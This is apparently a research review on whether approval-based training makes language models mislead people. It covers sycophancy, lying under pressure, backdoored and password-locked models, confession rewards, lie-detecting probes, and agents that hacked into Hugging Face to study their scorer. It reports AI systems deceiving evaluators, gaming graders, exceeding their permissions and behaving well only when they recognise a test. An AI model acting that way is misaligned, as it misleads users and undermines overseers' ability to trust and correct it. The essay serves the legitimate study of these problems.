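Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval improves answers or only makes them look better. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a reward model based either on people's ratings of similar arguments or on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' replies. In a second task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

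They then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after the training, with a bonus for judging correctly. The evaluators had three minutes for each question, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
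| Questions, ChatbotArena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three. The question-answering model had invented evidence before the training, but afterwards the invented evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments were more consistent. The coding model's faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

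In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a serious flaw in the question-answering task. During training, the model saw only the first few hundred words of each story, which in about 87% of cases were not enough to determine the answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. When they reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and to defend that choice.

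They then repeated the experiment using the ChatbotArena reward with a newer model, prompted it to reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference.

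Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems had been cut short. This flaw is smaller, so more of the programming result remains valid.

Ignorance therefore best explains the false answers in the question-answering task. The model usually had too little of the story to tell what happened, and training rewarded it for sounding sure anyway. This is a real danger of training on approval, but it differs from the case of the cracked bridge, where the oracle knows about the crack and the inspectors don't. To reproduce that case, researchers would need to give the model the whole story and withhold it from the reward model, a combination neither study reports. In that setup, training would favour false answers only where they were easier to make convincing than true ones.

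*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines "faking", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a useless answer. Across six published models from two families, those trained on people's preferences faked no more often than those trained only to imitate good examples. A comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate effect of preference training. Faking is also a poor measure of approval-seeking, since it deceives the person who asked but might please a developer who wants harmful requests to fail.

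### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback from users has already made a commercial system misleading. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

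OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had tested each change separately and found it beneficial. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

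OpenAI's own checks had the same weakness as the reward. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, and the company relied on the users' approval.

The episode is good evidence that changing whose approval counts can change what a model tells people, but weaker evidence about why. OpenAI changed several things at once and gives no results from versions that differed only in the thumbs-up reward. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the earlier version gave more balanced replies and the update probably did not erase the knowledge behind them. But the model need not have wanted a thumbs-up. If users rewarded agreement, training could have strengthened a habit of agreeing, as Turner's account would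 predict. It could also have strengthened a tendency to play a devoted friend, a character learned from human text.

OpenAI could have tested whether the flattering model wanted approval or just had a habit of agreeing by telling it that a particular user gives a thumbs-up only to criticism. A model that wanted approval would become critical, while one with a habit of agreeing would keep agreeing until further training changed it.

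### Giving way to a challenge

Flattery is hard to measure because changing one's answer to agree with someone is sometimes reasonable. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that give up an answer when a person questions it. It argues that they do this because training on human feedback has taught them to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that the first answer was wrong. The paper notes that a model that is really correcting itself looks the same from outside as one that is merely giving in, and that its experiments could not examine the models' internal workings.

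An honest model could also switch its answer when challenged. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and people challenge 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Of every 100 answers, they will challenge 20, of which 12 are wrong and 8 are right. A challenged answer therefore has a 60% chance of being wrong, so an honest model with no other evidence should switch.

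Researchers could remove this excuse by telling the model, truthfully, that a coin toss decides which answers the person will question. The challenge would then be uninformative, so the first answer would still have an 80% chance of being right, and an honest model should keep it. If the model believed the researchers and switched anyway, it would be doing so out of habit or to please. Asking it privately afterwards which answer is correct would help show whether its belief had changed or only its reply.

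### What models say under pressure

A more direct way to look for dishonesty is to find out what a model believes and then give it a reason to say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with about 1,500 examples, each built around a fact such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Put the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation with something to hide.
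2. Ask it about the same fact neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no facts add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, count them as the model's belief.
3. Use another language model to work out what each reply asserts, and count a lie when the statement under pressure contradicts the belief.

In the first results, from early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest rate in the main comparison. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

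Ignorance can't explain much of this, because the test compares each model's answers with those it gives when asked neutrally. Imitation of human text is also a poor explanation if it means repeating a popular mistake, since a model would probably repeat the mistake when asked neutrally too. The measurement isn't perfect, as the automated verdicts matched people's in 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases.

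Role-playing explains the results much better. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of pressure. One gives the model private facts and instructions that encourage it to tell the user something else. Another has it continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and a third is an outright request for disinformation. A model that complies may be acting like a ghostwriter, who can write a false press release without having any general tendency to deceive people who ask him questions.

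Ren and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving out obvious fiction and requests with no consequences. They also found that no single type of pressure produced a disproportionate share of the lies, so explicit requests for falsehoods don't explain all of them. In a follow-up, they asked GPT-4o about its statements in a way meant to take it out of its role, and its reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. They treat this as confirmation that the benchmark detects lies. The result does suggest that GPT-4o could tell its statements were false, but a model that had only been playing a role would also admit this once out of it.

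In an analysis that bears more directly on aims, they asked models to choose between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, and calculated how strongly each model preferred the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often on the benchmark, with a correlation of −0.52 on one version of the measure and a stronger one on another. This could be because a preference for honesty guided what the models said, or because the same training taught some models both to choose honest options on questionnaires and to refuse dishonest tasks, without either causing the other.

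The pressure to lie in these examples comes mainly from the assigned task, and they don't show whether a model also expects a better mark for lying. Højmark and colleagues compare two copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about the grader, and the same comparison would help here. Both copies would lie if the lies depended on the role, whereas only the copy that expected a reward for compliance would lie if they depended on approval.

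### What developers reported in 2026

Later models score much better on the benchmark. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card, or published testing report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The summary gives the model an honesty rate of 95.4% under the benchmark's pressure, equal to that of the best earlier Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% a year earlier, which is comparable if Anthropic used the benchmark's own formula.

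The formula gives full credit for avoiding the question, so a high score does not mean that a model usually tells the truth under pressure. In the original tests, no model stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question, refused to answer or shown no clear belief in more than a quarter of them. An oracle that refuses to discuss a crack is better than one that denies it, but the lorry driver still gets no warning.

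Another test in the same card is closer to the problem of pleasing a user. It measures how often a model corrects someone whose question rests on a false assumption. Claude Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time, and the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 76.0% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, Mythos Preview may have failed to notice that the assumption was false, rather than flattered the user. Researchers could identify the failures that come from ignorance by asking the model about each assumption separately. For the other failures, they could test whether the model corrects the assumption more often when told that someone other than the user holds it.

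Anthropic also reports progress on flattery. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) quotes the company's finding that Opus 4.7 leaves out important information much less often than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on both invented information and flattery.

These results count against the view that models inevitably flatter more as they improve. They are weaker evidence that the models have honesty as a goal, because developers know about these tests and train models to behave well in similar situations. A model that had learned to please honesty evaluators would also score well. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found the model more likely than other recent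 models to say that it might be in an evaluation, although one of the company's tools gave the opposite result. Anthropic responded by testing the model during internal use and in environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real work.

OpenAI looks for a related sign, verbalized metagaming, which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as a model reasoning in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. A week after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

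Reports from everyday use are less encouraging than the scores. According to *There are two distinct safety problems with handing off alignment research*, an essay based on its author's experience, current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. An approval-seeking system would be expected to cut corners on such tasks, but a system of limited ability would also do poor work on them without realising it. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving models equally difficult tasks and telling them which ones will be checked.

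### Training honesty where people can check

In 2021 Christiano proposed a more systematic test. Researchers would train a model to be honest on questions people can check, then see whether it was honest on questions they can't. The experimenters need to know the answers to the second group to score the model, but they must keep those answers out of training. A direct translator should stay accurate, while a human simulator should start giving the answers that poorly informed people would expect.

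Canavan and colleagues' 2026 experiment with distracting remarks was a limited version of this, because it tested classifiers attached to a model instead of the model's own answers.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, came closer to the original proposal. They took models that were dishonest in five situations and trained them to be honest on unrelated material, without any labels or examples from the situations themselves. Two of the situations used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three used models that researchers had specially trained to lie or hide something:

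- In one, taken from the MASK benchmark, the model's instructions gave it a role and a reason to lie.
- In another, it gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm.
- A specially trained model solved mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password.
- Another obeyed instructions written in a secret code and denied knowing about them.
- The last had a hidden objective of exploiting the flaws of reward models, and concealed it.

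The best honesty training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

Honesty training therefore carried over only partly to situations it had not covered, and the averages may overstate how much. Wang and colleagues chose the questions about harm so that Claude always got them wrong when harm was implied. Its score started at zero, so any change to the model could only raise it. Their published example has two options, and a model that guessed on questions like that would look honest half the time.

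In the password case, the model might have believed the wrong solutions it gave without the password. When Wang and colleagues had it continue the conversation as the user, it called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. It could therefore tell them apart better than chance, but far from reliably. Honesty training also made its solutions more accurate. Since that training contained no help with these problems, the model must already have had some ability it wasn't using.

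The secret code is closest to the questions people want an oracle for, because an overseer who couldn't read the code would have no way to catch the lie. But even here, the model could already put the relevant information into words, or could learn to with little training. These experiments didn't test the harder question about direct translation, which is whether a model can report knowledge it has never expressed, such as the meaning of an unusual pattern of gauge readings.

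They also provide little evidence about what ordinary training produces, since three of the five models lied because researchers had taught them to. Still, the model that exploited reward models shows that training can produce something like an approval-seeker when developers set out to make one. Its trainers gave it documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. In tests outside the training cases, it showed a general tendency to please reward models, which 47 separate habits would not explain. It seems to have used what it had read about its evaluators to work out what they would reward, as premise 4 of the argument about approval would lead us to expect.

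### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. These agents were not oracles, but they had turned from the task to the process that judged it, and an oracle with the same tendency would study its graders instead of the question.

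The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their results, and they put a lot of effort into getting past that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put such a check in place. A habit of satisfying the real scorer would not explain this effort, because the effort followed from what the agents believed about the scorer. Imitation may explain some of the way they talked to one another, but it is a less natural explanation of such sustained work on one scorer.

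It is still unclear whether a high score was the agents' ultimate goal. Many had impossible tasks, so they may have treated a passing score as the only way to finish the job. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do unless it expected to gain later. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour.

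OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident, which measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that a model only pretending to be well behaved could pass many of the company's published tests. The two models did behave differently, but Astra would get the same score whether it respected the limits or had learned that its developers were watching for violations.

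### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies compare a true answer with a single false one, so several explanations predict the same result. A question with more possible answers could separate them. Suppose an oracle has gauge readings that point clearly to a crack in girder 3 of a bridge. It also has information showing that the inspectors believe the crack is in girder 5, that according to textbooks cracks usually start in girder 1, and that a misprint in the marking scheme gives the point to anyone who answers girder 7.

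| What guides the answer | Answer |
|---|---|
| The aim of answering correctly | Girder 3 |
| Imitation of what people usually write | Girder 1 |
| Prediction of what the inspectors believe | Girder 5 |
| The aim of earning the mark | Girder 7 |

To check for ignorance, the researchers would first ask the oracle to interpret the same readings in a setting with no inspectors or marks. To check for role-playing, they would ask the question once plainly and once with instructions to speak for the roads authority. They would also need to vary which girder they paired with which explanation, in case the oracle tended to pick certain numbers.

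The oracle could still answer "girder 7" out of a habit of predicting marks, without wanting to earn them. Someone who wants a thing will usually look for other ways to get it. To test for this, the researchers could let the oracle choose between two inspectors before it saw the question, one of whom gave everyone full marks. A system that only predicted marks would have no reason to prefer the generous inspector. If the oracle consistently chose him, but stopped once the marks had no further consequences, that would suggest it wanted approval as a means to something else. If it kept choosing him, it might want approval for its own sake, though the choice could also be left over from training.

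The experiment depends on the oracle believing what the researchers tell it. A model that suspected a test of honesty might answer "girder 3" because it expected the real evaluators to want that answer. Researchers would have to hide such questions among ordinary work, which is getting harder as models become better at noticing tests.

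## Which methods make current models report what they believe?

An answer is dishonest only if it differs from what the model believes, so any test of honesty first has to establish whether the model has a belief and what it is. We usually assume that a person has one, but a language model might answer that a girder is sound when asked directly, bet that it is unsound when offered odds, and have no settled view behind either response.

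### When a model counts as believing something

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if it acts as we would predict a rational system with those beliefs and desires to act. This view attributes beliefs based on behaviour alone, regardless of how the network stores them.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) asks for more. It looks for something inside the network that represents what the model takes to be true, and it sets four conditions:

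- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on subjects the model should know about.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that if "the girder is cracked" gets 90%, "the girder is not cracked" gets about 10%.
- Uniformity: the same representation works across subjects, such as bridges and medieval history.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it acts.

Information in a network is a belief only if the network uses it. Suppose part of an oracle's network becomes active whenever the gauges show a crack, but switching that part off changes none of the oracle's answers or choices. The network then contains information about the crack, but that information is not a belief.

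Smolin and Wilder tested the behavioural view. They gave models 500 cases in each of three subjects: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment gave the higher result. They asked 16 questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, sometimes on stated terms such as a bet at two-to-one odds. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. If P is the chance that the model decides "yes", their formula is

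ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)).

Here α sets how readily the model decides "yes", and β sets how closely its decisions follow its belief. If α is 0 and β is 1, a model with a belief of 0.6 decides "yes" 60% of the time. If β is 5 instead, it decides "yes" 88% of the time, which is close to acting on a fixed threshold.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. The predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate even when the researchers fitted the formula to two subjects and applied it to the third. They also found that a capable model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of z, so asking a model what it believes is a reasonable way to start.

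This is good evidence that capable models have something stable to report, at least on yes-or-no questions where they have no obvious reason to lie. It doesn't show that z is the model's own best estimate, because a human simulator that worked out what a doctor would conclude about each patient would also base its 16 answers on one number.

Smolin and Wilder cite contrary evidence from earlier studies, in which models acted against their stated beliefs, gave probabilities that broke the rules of probability, or contradicted themselves when researchers reframed a problem. People do these things too, and Smolin and Wilder found the effects much weaker in the most capable models. But they also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so its answer in a fresh conversation may not be what it believes halfway through another one.

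Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this makes many supposed examples of lying doubtful. Researchers often put a model in a situation that encourages deception and label its answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says elsewhere. But the situation may have changed what the model believes. For example, if the oracle says the girder is sound after being given a forged inspection report, that answer could be sincere even though it contradicts an earlier one.

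A model that clearly believes the opposite of what it says may still not be trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues compare such a model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second, simpler explanation is more likely.

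They raise the same doubt about a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model might have planned this concealment or picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believed about the monitor and see whether its summaries changed.

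Wang and colleagues count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, even if the model has no intention to deceive or was only confused for a moment. They chose this definition because someone with access to the model but no outside knowledge could in principle detect every such statement. Their honesty rates therefore measure whether answers match beliefs, not what the model was trying to do.

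### Training on examples of honesty

In a November 2025 study, Wang and colleagues compared many ways of making dishonest models honest. One of the simplest worked best. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write about 10,000 sets of instructions that would lead a model to deceive people. One set told a car mechanic's assistant to play down dangerous faults. They then added an instruction to be honest, collected the model's replies, and trained the dishonest models to imitate those replies.

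In half of the examples, the model confessed to having deceptive instructions. In the other half, it admitted to a lie it had just told. For instance, the mechanic's assistant told a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes was normal. When the driver asked whether that advice was honest, the model said it was not.

This training nearly doubled the average honesty rate in the five test situations, although none of its examples came from them. Any further training might have reduced the lying, so Wang and colleagues trained other copies on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text for comparison. Training on honesty had a clearly larger effect.

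They also tried changing only the prompt. In one prompt, they wrote that the assistant was completely honest and would reveal its true intentions. In another, they described a special mode in which the model could write only the truth. Some odder prompts worked surprisingly well, including one that had the model write as an author explaining how he composes an assistant's lines. Combining the special mode with honesty training gave the highest average.

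The average hides large differences between the five situations:

| What the model was dishonest about | Result |
|---|---|
| Facts it had a role-based reason to deny | Near or above 80% honest with the best method |
| Answers to questions from users who seemed to intend harm | Near or above 80% honest with the best method |
| Instructions written in a secret code | Near or above 80% honest with the best method |
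| Mathematics it solved well only when given a password | The best method recovered 58% of its performance with the password |
| Its hidden objective of exploiting reward models | 36% honest after training, 10% with prompting |

The model with the hidden objective is the most relevant to this dispute because it was asked about its own goals. It was also the hardest to make honest. However, Wang and colleagues could not be sure how well it knew its own objective, so some of its false denials may have been mistakes.

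They then tested whether a model could detect its own lies. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking the model to check a transcript for false statements scored 0.82. Asking a copy trained for honesty, with the honest-mode prompt, scored 0.88.

The 0.82 is evidence about the models' motives. A system trying to protect a lie would also call it true when asked about it later. These models often didn't, including those trained to lie, so most of them had probably learned to say certain false things in certain contexts without acquiring a broader aim of hiding the truth. But Wang and colleagues point out that they made little effort to train a model that would defend its lies consistently, and such a model would be much harder to catch.

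Prompts don't change a model's weights, so they can't give it a lasting goal. When an instruction makes a model honest, it shows that the model had the honest answer available and was following whatever instructions it was given. If a user left out the instruction, or a company wrote a different one, the model would give a different answer.

Training does change the network, and here the change extended to situations the examples didn't cover. When Wang and colleagues tried to teach honesty only to an "honest" character, the ordinary assistant also became more honest, while the "honest" character still sometimes lied. Either a goal of telling the truth or a habit of admitting deception when asked would explain a change this broad, and nearly all the examples show a model answering a question about its own deception. A better test of the goal would be whether the model volunteers a fact nobody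 asked about, or finds another way to warn the user when its usual answer would mislead.

### Paying separately for a confession

Training on examples requires somebody to produce honest answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without them. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a request and receives the usual reward, which combines correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities.
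2. A further instruction asks for a confession. The model lists what its answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for its accuracy and completeness. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

Separate marks are meant to remove a motive for hiding things. Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task. If one mark covers everything it writes, it would lose that mark by admitting the cheating, so it does better to stay silent. With separate marks, it keeps the mark for the program and earns a second one for admitting the cheating.

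The model might still try to earn the second mark with a false denial. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect it not to. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them pays better. Now let d be the chance that the judge of the confession accepts a false denial, and h the chance that it accepts a truthful admission. Honesty earns more whenever

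h > d.

Barak and colleagues call honesty "the path of least resistance". If the judge is as easy to fool as the tests were, d is 0.5. A model that confesses can point to the line of code where it cheated, and a judge can check one line more easily than search a whole program for faults. If h is 0.9, confessing earns almost twice as much on average as denying.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this is apparently a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, for instance over ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the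 model hadn't noticed.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a specified number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's actual length, and the judge accepted it. The answers got worse as their scores rose, but the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure.

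This is impressive, because rewards from an evaluator who is easy to fool usually push a system to fool that evaluator. But it depends on a fault that is obvious once someone points it out. For example, anyone with a reason to doubt the label can count the words in a sentence.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state that it had failed a requirement and less likely to say it was unsure. The one apparent exception was a test in which the developers told the model that they would not release it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these confessions as borderline cases, but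 the missing explanation is the important part for anyone who wants to know what a model is aiming at.

Confession training neither gives a system the goal of honesty nor relies on it having that goal. A system that cared only about its marks would confess whenever h was greater than d, just as an approval-seeking oracle tells the truth about the cracked bridge when it expects the inspectors to find the crack. This makes the method attractive, because it could work on a system whose goals are bad, but it also means that the reliability of the confessions depends on the reliability of the judge.

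Suppose the oracle says that the bridge will hold, and the judge of its confession can't interpret the gauges. The judge accepts a denial 99% of the time because it looks flawless, but accepts an admission perhaps 80% of the time because it depends on readings the judge can't follow. The oracle therefore does better by denying. A judge who believed every admission would remove this incentive, but would also reward false admissions.

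The separation covers only the marks a system receives in training. A confession can still do serious damage to any longer-term goals the system has. Developers who read that a model has tricked their tests will probably repair the tests, and perhaps retrain the model. A system that foresaw this and wanted to keep its current goals would still have a motive to stay silent. OpenAI's results suggest that its model did not act on any such motive in the cases tested, but the most worrying systems would be the ones best able to predict the consequences of confessing.

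A confession also covers only what the developers thought to ask about, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. It comes after the answer, so if the oracle tells a lorry driver that the bridge will hold and then confesses that its gauges show a crack, the driver is safe only if somebody reads the confession in time.

### Looking for truth inside the network

An evaluator who can see inside the network doesn't have to rely on the model's answers, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out methods that look inside. The best-known early attempt is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find a model's beliefs without giving the model or the search the right answers.

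They took a large set of yes-or-no questions and turned each into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". They recorded the network's internal activity on each statement and subtracted the average for all the "yes" statements or all the "no" statements, so that the words themselves would not give the answer away. They then trained a probe, a very small classifier that turns this activity into a probability. If p⁺ is its probability for the "yes" statement and p⁻ its probability for the "no" statement, training minimises the average of

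(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when the probe strongly favors one of them. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 on the first term and 0.04 on the second, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 has zero loss on the first term but 0.25 on the second.

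The formula contains no labels, so evaluators can't introduce their mistakes through it. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues prompted a model to answer wrongly, which suggested that the network still represented the correct answer while outputting a wrong one.

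The weakness is that many things besides truth come in consistent pairs. "The inspectors will say the girder is sound" and "the inspectors will say it is not sound" fit together as well as the corresponding claims about the girder, so a probe that found the inspectors' opinion could also reach a loss of zero. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. When they added an irrelevant word to the statements at random, the probe tended to detect the word instead of the truth.

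*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* similarly suggests that many structures in a network will be roughly coherent, even over a wider range of sentences. A search for beliefs therefore also has to check whether a structure is accurate and whether the network uses it. Labels help with accuracy, but Canavan and colleagues found that a probe trained on correct labels can still track a distracting feature.

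The later study by Wang and colleagues gives further reason for doubt. They trained a probe on Claude Haiku 3.5's activity as it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probe on lies the model told while playing a role. On the same scale as before, the probe scored 0.70, while earlier researchers had reached 0.96 with a Llama model. Reading only the activity at the last word of the reply raised the score to 0.82. The probes did poorly on the model with the hidden objective. Wang and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding to the network's activity a pattern meant to represent honesty. When asked to identify lies, the steered model scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

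In Haiku 3.5, however, Wang and colleagues found a pattern that represented the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and used it to identify every lie in the test about harmful questions. They suggest that detectors built for one kind of lie might work better than general ones. But a pattern tied to multiple-choice options may not meet the condition of uniformity. A developer who wanted to know whether an oracle was lying about bridges might have to find a separate pattern for bridges, then check it against answers that nobody may know.

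Reading a network's internal states does not change its goals. Developers might therefore want to train on the results, but *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Probes usually look for a single property, such as truth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to look for whatever a model could put into words at a given moment. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea by comparison with people, who can describe their plan for a shopping trip but not how their brain adjusts their posture while they read.

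A network calculates in layers, each of which takes the activity of the previous one and passes on a changed version. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in its activity h would affect the final layer's activity, from which the model produces words. They average this over 1,000 passages of text:

J(ℓ) = 𝔼[∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)].

Multiplying the activity at any layer by J approximately ranks the words that the activity disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts, not just what it is about to say in this one.

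In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it replied, "soccer" ranked high. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. In a larger set of these trials, the substituted word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They then split the network's representation of each concept into the part their method picks out and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping that part alone put the new word among the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of what the network represented about a concept was therefore in a form it could hardly report.

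This gives some experimental support to the distinction between knowing something and being able to say it, which the problem of the diamond in the vault depends on. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word, it predicted correctly, but "past" did not appear among the words it was ready to say. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. Encouragingly, the question had put the information into a form the model could report. But English has a word for the past tense, and nobody has tested whether a question can do the same for a pattern of gauge readings that has no name.

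The method can also expose things that a model leaves out of its answer. During a safety test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed one of its research teams. While the model read the results, the words it was ready to say included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so it had apparently concluded that someone was trying to trick it. It didn't mention this in its answer, which ignored the results and reported research progress it had made up.

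A list of words is not enough to tell what a model believes. "Crack" might appear because the oracle believes that the girder is cracked, or because it is considering the possibility and about to reject it. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it the means and a motive to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Leverage", "threatening" and "murder" appeared, but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, and when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising a test, which is a serious worry for tests of honesty too.

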